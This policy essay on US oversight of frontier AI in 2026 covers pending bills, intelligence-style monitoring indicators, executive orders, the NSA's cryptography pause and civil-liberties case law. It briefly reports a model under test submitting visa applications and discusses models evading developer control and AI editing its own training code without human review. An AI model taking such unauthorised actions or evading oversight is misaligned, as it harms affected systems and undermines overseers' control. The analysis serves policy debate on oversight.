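The Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might have to decide whether to use those powers without the evaluators and reports that the Act is supposed to provide.

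The MONITOR Act would set up full licensing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the June executive order left participation voluntary. Under licensing, developers bear the burden of official delay, because they cannot release a model until it is approved. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an earlier plan for pre-release checks, warned that they would be effective only if the testing agency could keep up with every frontier model. An understaffed regulator would have to delay models it had not examined or approve them after a hasty review.

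The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent organisations. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, defended that choice in a statement on Capitol Releases when the first version of FRONTIER appeared. He argued that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with about five labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of labs weakens the case for a market, since a verifier that loses one client may lose a fifth of its business.

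The June draft behind FRONTIER gives some idea of how reporting and penalties might work. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would have had to report potential hazards that a verifier found, and pay $1 million for each violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so officials could have learned from near misses. But the penalty was small for the largest developers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The fine is less than a millionth of that, so a developer of that size would fear a blocked release far more.

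### Anthropic's alternative

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

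A company spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". The proposals have some advantages over wide official discretion, because a judge has no stake in the administration's disputes with a particular company, and developers know roughly where they stand when the threshold is stated. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and writes that it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

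Whether a court would block a release depends heavily on how it interprets "imminent". Suppose evaluators think there is a 5 percent chance that a new model will help somebody start an epidemic within two years that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths, a hundred times the number in the draft, but a judge might still decide that a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening is not imminent. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse approval on the same evidence. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline numbers, and asks whether the company that would be liable should write the first draft of the test.

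Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so supporters will need Republican votes. Of these proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far.

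### What supporters concede

Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Officials might delay one company's model and let a similar one through, or punish a developer whose managers had criticised the government. He replies that discretion also lets officials respond in proportion, starting with informal advice. That is a reason to allow discretion, but it does little for a company that has been treated unfairly. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help more. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. Allowing an appeal after an urgent order would protect companies without making officials win a case before acting.

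Flexible oversight also leaves companies unsure how to comply, a problem it shares with liability. Under negligence law, however, a developer learns for certain what care a court considers reasonable only after somebody has been hurt, while a supervised company can ask its supervisor beforehand.

Supervisors may also take on more tasks over time. An office that began by overseeing biological weapons risks could move into privacy or discrimination, which would burden companies and distract officials from the worst dangers. Wills would limit its mandate to the most capable developers and the most serious risks, and leave other problems to other regulators. A later legislature could still widen the mandate after a scandal.

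Wills also concedes that supervisors can become too deferential, especially when companies offer them much higher salaries. He thinks governments can still attract good people by offering them a chance to serve the public and real authority over important decisions. An office that could only give advice would presumably be less attractive.

Finally, supervisors would be a target for hackers, because they would know the secrets of several rival developers and one breach could expose them all. NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised a related concern that the audits and data-sharing rules in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. Officials could reduce the danger by examining models on company premises and never copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their notes would still need protection, because a list of the weaknesses they had found in each company's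 safeguards would be useful to a foreign spy.

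## The case for monitoring run as intelligence work

A supervisor of the kind Wills describes would get most of its information from the developers it oversees and none from developers abroad. Supporters of intelligence-style monitoring want to address both problems by using sources that developers do not control.

### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle with four main steps. A decision-maker asks a question, collectors gather relevant information, analysts judge what it means, and the agency delivers their judgement to the decision-maker, a step called dissemination. The answer usually raises new questions, and the cycle starts again.

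Many reporting systems leave out the first step, which is deciding what the regulator would do if a report were alarming. A regulator can collect a safety report from every developer each quarter without having made that decision.

Indicators-and-warning analysis applies the cycle to dangers that officials can foresee in outline. Analysts work out what would have to happen before the feared event and list the signs. An army that means to invade has to move fuel forward, cancel leave and set up field hospitals, so analysts who fear an invasion look for those things. Because the list is written beforehand, collectors know what to look for, and analysts find it harder to explain away each sign as it appears.

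### Is a developer close to automating its own research?

Suppose the US Commerce Secretary puts this question to a team of analysts. They would first have to define it, and one reasonable version is whether a company's AI systems could, within a year, do most of the work of designing and training their successors. If they could, capabilities might grow faster than officials can write rules or power companies can repair their software. The analysts could then draw up a list like this one.

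| Indicator | Possible sources | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents finish research projects lasting weeks with no human help | The developer's test results, repeated by government testers | Whether to ask for monthly reports instead of quarterly ones |
| Much more computing power goes to the company's own agents | Developer reports, checked against chip purchases and electricity use | Whether to send a team to examine the company's research |
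| The company uses its best model internally for longer before release | Staff interviews; gaps between internal and public test scores | Whether to test models before staff start to use them |
| Managers drop human review of changes that AI makes to training code | Internal logs; employees | Whether to require human approval of such changes |
| Research output grows while the company hires fewer researchers | Job advertisements, publications, departing staff | Whether to look for stronger evidence |
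| Foreign spies try harder to steal the company's research | Classified reporting | Whether to help the company protect its data centres |

The share of code that AI writes would be a poor indicator to add. It could approach 100 percent while people still chose every experiment, and it would then stop changing when analysts most needed it to change.

A good indicator is common when the feared development is near and rare when it is not. Analysts can express this as a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the sign if the development is near divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. They then update their estimate with a simple rule:

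new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the analysts start with a 20 percent estimate, or odds of 1 to 4, that the developer is within a year of automating its research. They think that at any monthly review they would see a sharp rise in computing power for internal agents 60 percent of the time if the company were that close and 15 percent of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 4. Seeing the rise would move the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 11 percent. If the analysts saw both the rise and a fall in hiring, a weaker sign with a ratio of 2, the odds would reach 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

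The second step is valid only if the two signs are independent. If both came from the same company report, one misleading report could account for both, so the analysts should raise their estimate by less. The need for independent signs is the main technical reason for combining sources.

The same figures show how often the list would produce false alarms. Suppose the team reviewed each of five developers every month and none was close to automating its research. With a 15 percent chance of a false alarm at each review, the computing-power indicator alone would produce about nine false alarms a year. The analysts could limit the damage by responding to a single sign with something that takes little effort, such as a phone call to the company, and saving more demanding responses for when several signs appear together.

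These percentages are made up, and a real team's would be partly guesswork. Analysts who watched for invasions could study how armies had mobilised before, but nobody has a record of companies that automated their research or nearly did. Writing the numbers down still has some value, because a colleague can dispute a figure of 15 percent more easily than vague unease.

The American version of this exercise would run into trouble at the dissemination stage. The analysts might report a 67 percent chance and recommend keeping human approval for changes to the training code. The Commerce Secretary has no clear power to require this today, although the draft SAFE AI Act would create that power.

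### What intelligence methods add

Complaints and lawsuits would be of little use in this example, because a company that automated its research would not injure anybody at first. Its staff might welcome the change, and its customers would notice only that the next model was better. If a spy copied a model's weights and the developer never detected the theft, there would also be nobody to complain.

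Chinese laboratories do not report to the US Commerce Department, and American law cannot require them to. Yet their progress affects what American officials should do. If a foreign laboratory were two years behind, officials could delay a risky American release without losing much strategic advantage, but a gap of two months would make them more reluctant to do so. Only an agency that collects information overseas can give them an independent estimate of the gap.

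Some threat information is also classified, and safety tests may be worse without it. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a type of industrial control system. A civilian tester may rate the flaw moderately serious. An intelligence analyst might know that a hostile state has been looking for that flaw for years, and that several American water utilities still use the system. The government could not publish this information or give it to every tester, so someone with a clearance has to compare it with the model's results.

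Officials can also combine sources to check what companies tell them. A developer might say that its research agents are still a small trial. If its new data centre was running at full load while its product sales were flat, an analyst would have good reason to ask where the computing power was going. Officials who relied only on the company's reports might not know to ask this. The company would have to explain, though the explanation might be innocent, such as a large training run.

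The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended that agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. It is hard to say how well anyone can measure compute from outside, but the recommendation is reasonable in principle, because a company that knows officials have another source will probably take more care over its own figures.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has argued for horizon-scanning, the search for early signs of developments that nobody has yet asked about. This helps with a weakness of indicator lists, which cover only the dangers their writers thought of. Horizon-scanning is harder to do well than checking a list, because an analyst with a list knows when to stop, while almost any new paper or product might count as an early sign of something. A small horizon-scanning team would probably be more useful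 if it proposed new questions for the indicator analysts than if it sent its own warnings to ministers.

American law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect on companies and people in the United States. A lawful version of this approach would therefore have to rely mainly on public data, commercial records, foreign intelligence collection and information from developers. During 2026 the Trump administration built a similar system, with developers providing most of the information.

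### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secrets. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

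A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, such as a hospital or a utility, receives the model. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

This design has weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that large developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking. The order therefore does little to help answer the question in the worked example.

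Critics on the other side think the order is less voluntary than it looks. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, objected that the NSA designates models using "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Developers cannot refuse the designation, though they can refuse to hand over a model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

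The label has no legal consequence under the order itself, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer could reasonably worry that a secret label would make a similar demand more likely.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors receive the results.

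Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The four layers could generate the sort of evidence an analyst would want, but the auditors report to the company's board, and no layer sends their findings to the government.

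Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of three vice chairs. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries among the other members. The Force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

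Its first case came quickly, when Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman's account that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) treats the response as a mandate. The legal basis for it is less clear. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's members discussed no new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on 15 October. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force is concentrating on existing law.

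Existing law may still give the warning some force. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one might face a case. That would be reactive enforcement of a voluntary promise. The FTC would have a harder time suing a company that merely told the White House about an incident three weeks late.

At the October meeting, the Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, took on building a reporting system. Stan describes it as a way for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). This system comes closer to the collection step of an intelligence cycle than anything else the administration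 has proposed, but it still depends on companies to notice and report problems.

In early December the six companies agreed to dates for meeting the accord's promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on time and have no findings for a year.

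| Step in 2026 | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Early access to the most cyber-capable models | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers, although the NSA can designate a model without consent |
| Accord, 29 September | Four layers of controls and audits | None of its own |
| Force's warning on incidents, October | Prompt notification and correction | No new rule; any penalty would need an existing law |
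| Deadlines, early December | Auditors, safety teams and standards by set dates | None of their own |

### From watching to asking for restraint

Meanwhile, the NSA was doing more than testing models. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

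All three companies paused their code-breaking work, according to two unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, but no immediate threat.

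The NSA is now considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do with AI in cryptography, and demanding a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

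This episode is good evidence for part of the case for intelligence work. The NSA understood what the companies had found, and officials kept the matter secret for months. The pause also left less for a foreign spy to steal while the government prepared its warning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case".

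The disclosure is weaker evidence for independent collection, because the companies volunteered the information and no analyst had to piece it together from electricity data or job advertisements. Officials learned of the danger because developers trusted them enough to describe it. If the next disclosure leads to a clearance requirement that halts a research team for a year, another company may decide to say less.

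The pause also shows how an agency can acquire regulatory power without a law. An agency that would normally only warn others also asked for the pause. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies can in theory refuse a request, but those that need government contracts and export permissions may find it difficult to do so.

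### Secrecy and foreign threats

Critics object that intelligence agencies have the wrong habits for domestic safety oversight. The agencies keep their findings secret by default, whereas a safety regulator does much of its good by publishing them. When aviation investigators publish the cause of a crash, every airline can check its own aircraft for the same fault. A classified finding about one developer's model might never reach the other developers, let alone the hospitals that use their products. Outside scientists could not check the finding, so an analyst's mistake might go uncorrected for years.

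Intelligence agencies also rank dangers by what foreign enemies might do. That approach suits cyberattacks and stolen weights much better than a chatbot that harms teenagers, and it may leave too little attention for a model that escapes its developer's control without foreign involvement. The Congressional Research Service sees the June order as continuing a shift from AI safety to security against outside threats. The Force's chair, Clayton, is an example of the problem because he will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

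The agencies also have interests of their own. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so seeing every new weakness first could help it spy, and it might prefer to leave some weaknesses open. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president also told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency waiting to use a model has a reason to hope the model passes its safety tests.

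Defenders of the arrangement reply that secrecy is sometimes safer. Publishing the cyber benchmark would help developers train for the test and show attackers which skills the government fears most. Publishing the details of a broken encryption method before banks had replaced it would be worse. VandeHei also argues that only the NSA has the staff and technical skill to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. That is plausible for encryption but seems too strong for testing in general. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models from inside a civilian department, and the American testing centre is weak at least partly because its budget is small.

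The reply justifies giving intelligence agencies a part in oversight, but not putting them in charge of it. Cleared analysts could keep the classified benchmark, estimate how far foreign rivals had got, and pass their conclusions to a civilian regulator. The regulator would then decide what to require and give reasons that a court could review, in private if necessary. Officials could handle a case like the visa applications almost entirely in the open, because the public already knows that visa systems exist and that AI agents sometimes misuse them. A flaw in encryption would need much more secrecy, at least until the repairs were finished.

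Congress would have to create that regulator first. Until it does, the NSA's warnings will go to a White House task force that has no statutory power of its own over developers, and officials will be tempted to keep relying on private requests.

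## The civil-liberties case for limiting what the state collects

When the NSA privately asks a developer to pause its research, no judge reviews the request. Civil-liberties advocates want officials to use legal powers instead, with limits on what those powers let them collect. They argue from past experience that officials misuse records, that later officials inherit them, and that many of the people in them had nothing to do with the original danger. This argument does not depend on frontier AI being safe.

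### Whose information officials would see

A developer has the weakest claim to privacy, because it is a large business and most of its secrets are commercial. Its employees have more to lose, since an official who interviews them may learn who objected to a release or who dislikes the administration. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and debts, and developers keep many of these conversations in logs. Cloud customers, who rent computing power from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, include newspapers and hospitals as well as AI laboratories. Independent researchers are easy to mistake for criminals, because someone testing whether a model will write malware makes much the same requests as someone who wants the malware.

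The table ranks four kinds of information from least to most intrusive.

| Information | What it can reveal | Who has most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals | The size and timing of training runs | The developer |
| Test results | What a model can do and where its safeguards fail | The developer; outside testers |
| Staff interviews | Opinions, disagreements, who raised concerns | Employees |
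| User logs | Health, politics, relationships, unpublished work | Users, including journalists and researchers |

The ranking depends on how much detail officials ask for. A developer's quarterly total reveals almost nothing about any person, but an hourly record of what each cloud customer ran could reveal a good deal.

Officials can answer many important questions without user logs. An analyst who wants to know whether a developer is close to automating its research needs test results, compute figures and perhaps interviews, but not customers' conversations. Logs matter mainly for catching misuse, such as a user seeking help with a biological weapon.

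Reactive enforcement can also expose users. In 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Almost none of the people who wrote them had any part in the dispute.

### Reports that a company must file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against a duty to file reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court sided with the Federal Trade Commission, which had told salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency could demand such reports even out of "official curiosity" if the demand was within its authority, was not too indefinite and sought reasonably relevant information.

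A law requiring quarterly compute totals and test results would probably meet this standard. Nobody has tested how far a supervisor could go beyond a fixed list. A demand for everything relevant to catastrophic risk might be too indefinite, and a right to request any document at any time would be easier to challenge than a standard form.

The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep records and report customers' large cash transactions to the government. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the domestic reporting rules against the banks' challenge. It declined to decide the depositors' Fourth Amendment claim because they had not shown that the reports covered their own transactions. Justice Powell, whose vote the majority needed along with Justice Blackmun's, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise substantial constitutional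 questions.

A duty to report customers who buy enormous amounts of computing power looks much like the bank rule, but a duty to report users for worrying conversations would be closer to the extension that troubled Powell.

The bank rule also shows how a power can grow without anyone voting to expand it. The reporting threshold was still $10,000 half a century later, when inflation had made that sum worth much less, and in 2023 financial institutions filed about 20 million of these reports. Similarly, as chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold chosen to cover five companies may eventually cover hundreds.

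### Inspections and the right to object first

Inspectors who enter a building face stricter rules than agencies that ask for reports. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed that they needed one. But a judge could approve inspections of a whole area under reasonable standards, based for example on the age of the buildings, even if the inspectors had no reason to suspect a particular home.

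This is useful to supporters of proactive monitoring. Congress could let a judge approve a schedule of visits to every frontier developer, without evidence against any of them, and still keep officials from singling out a developer that had criticised the government.

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard because the state closely regulated such businesses to fight car theft. Such a search requires a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a law that limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

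The Supreme Court has since made it harder for a supervisor to treat AI developers as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, Justice Sotomayor (2015) wrote for a five-to-four majority that struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court did so because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. The Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) lists the four industries the Court treated as closely regulated: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels differed because they posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

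Frontier AI arguably poses such a risk, but it lacks the listed industries' history of heavy regulation. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, also reads the decision as narrowing the exception. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a new licensing law could create a closely regulated industry almost immediately. A legislature that wants to place evaluators inside developers would be legally safer giving companies a quick hearing when they object to a demand.

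This need not let a company destroy evidence. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an administrative subpoena would provide enough review, and that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can seize the register while the hotel challenges the search.

### Conversations that a developer holds

A hotel can object to a search of its register, but the guests listed in it may never learn of the search. AI users have the same problem when the state searches a company's records of their conversations. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records, because the customer gave the information to someone else. A literal reading of that rule would let any official with a valid demand obtain chatbot conversations.

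*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule. The FBI had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search and generally required a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and he could hardly avoid creating them. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider.

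A chat log resembles an email more than a bank statement, and is often more revealing than a location record, so users have a good argument that officials need a warrant to read one. But the Carpenter majority called its decision narrow, and the case did not involve a regulator collecting logs with the names removed to study misuse of a model. A user might also have trouble challenging the collection in court, because developers can hand over logs without the user knowing. Congress could settle much of this by barring the regulator from demanding identifiable logs without a warrant.

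### Making cloud providers identify customers

Anyone monitoring compute eventually has to ask who is using it. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. President Biden's AI order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when Biden left office, and Trump then revoked Biden's order.

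Supporters compare these checks to those that banks carry out, and point out that export controls on chips achieve less if a Chinese laboratory can rent the same chips under a false name. But a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule aimed at a few foreign laboratories could end anonymous cloud computing for everybody, including a dissident who runs a website from a rented server.

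In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme, in which computing providers would check and report only customers whose computing power approached the amount needed to train a frontier model. Few customers buy that much, and most of those are companies. However, a customer could stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. Officials might then ask for a lower threshold or a shared customer database, either of which would expose many more people.

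### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to say certain things, as well as from censorship. Courts are most lenient when the government requires companies to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned the lawyer's own services.

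*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled that the notice probably violated the First Amendment because it did not describe the centres' own services and its subject was controversial.

The most relevant case for AI, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Judge Milan Smith, 2024), is about social media. California required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content. A federal appeals court reversed a decision that had let the state enforce the rule. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. According to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk*, the judges thought California could have asked whether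 a company moderated certain kinds of speech without making it define them.

The same court had blocked another California law that required reports on how platforms might expose children to harmful but lawful speech. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the judges objected that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State".

These cases suggest that a regulator can more safely ask for a model's test score than for the company's opinion of it. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, risk-management frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), among other duties. These include both facts, such as the date of an incident, and material that is partly judgement, such as a company's account of which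 risks are catastrophic. Leaving out such judgements would make the law easier to defend in court but the reports less useful, since a supervisor often most needs to see a developer's reasoning.

Much of the law here is unsettled. Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues* calls the question of what counts as a "standard business report" messy. Courts may more readily tolerate a confidential report to a safety agency than a public one. They have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a Florida federal judge declined to say that it was.

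### How collection powers have spread

Civil-liberties advocates rely heavily on the FBI's history. In 1956 the Bureau began COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt the American Communist Party. Over the next 15 years it extended its methods to white supremacists, civil-rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up people's marriages and get them fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape recorded in bugged hotel rooms and a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The programme came to light after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971.

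A Senate investigation led by Frank Church in 1975 and 1976 found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters within the United States, and that three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA and its predecessor millions of telegrams since the 1940s. The telegraph case is the closest parallel to AI oversight. The companies cooperated without a warrant because officials had appealed to their patriotism and promised to protect them. The NSA's predecessor had sought foreign messages, but the NSA later searched its intercepts for the names of American anti-war activists.

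Congress and the White House responded with new limits. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, still governs much intelligence work. It lets agencies collect information on "United States persons" only in listed categories and under procedures that the Attorney General approves. It also requires them to use the least intrusive feasible techniques. A company incorporated in the United States generally counts as a US person, so these limits cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as their American users. But agencies may collect information with consent, which helps explain why voluntary reporting suits them. A president can also rewrite the order without Congress.

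Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies make American communications and cloud providers hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases, where the FBI can search for them without a warrant. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021, including searches for people arrested at protests and donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024 Congress widened the law to cover more companies with access to communications equipment, which could include data-centre owners.

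This history suggests that collection powers spread most easily when nobody outside the agency examines their use, though it doesn't prove that every such power grows. Auditors found the improper searches because the FBI had to keep records of them. After the rules tightened, the official count of searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 5,500 in 2024. COINTELPRO, which had no comparable checks, ran for 15 years.

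Civilian agencies can misuse records too. Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, used the agency's private mortgage data to accuse several of the president's opponents of fraud, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation article republished by Techdirt. The accused denied wrongdoing. After an earlier case against one of them, New York attorney general Letitia James, collapsed, two grand juries refused to indict her. In June 2026 the president made Pulte acting Director of National Intelligence. Moving AI oversight from the NSA to the Commerce Department would keep developers' records away from officials whose job is surveillance, but it would not remove the risk of misuse.

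### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer has to worry about retaliation even if officials never misuse its data. Anthropic's contracts with the Department of War (the Defense Department) prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the president told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

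Officials then designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation 2–1.

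| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risk | Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition | A broader 2018 law covered it, whatever its motives |
| Reason for the designation | Public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Officials owed one beforehand and showed no urgency | Officials could offer one afterwards |
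| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts differed more sharply on why officials had acted. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on an official memo that attributed the higher risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

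Defenders of the Pentagon see an ordinary dispute with a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The department could have bought another model, as Lin accepted, but that does not explain why officials needed to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

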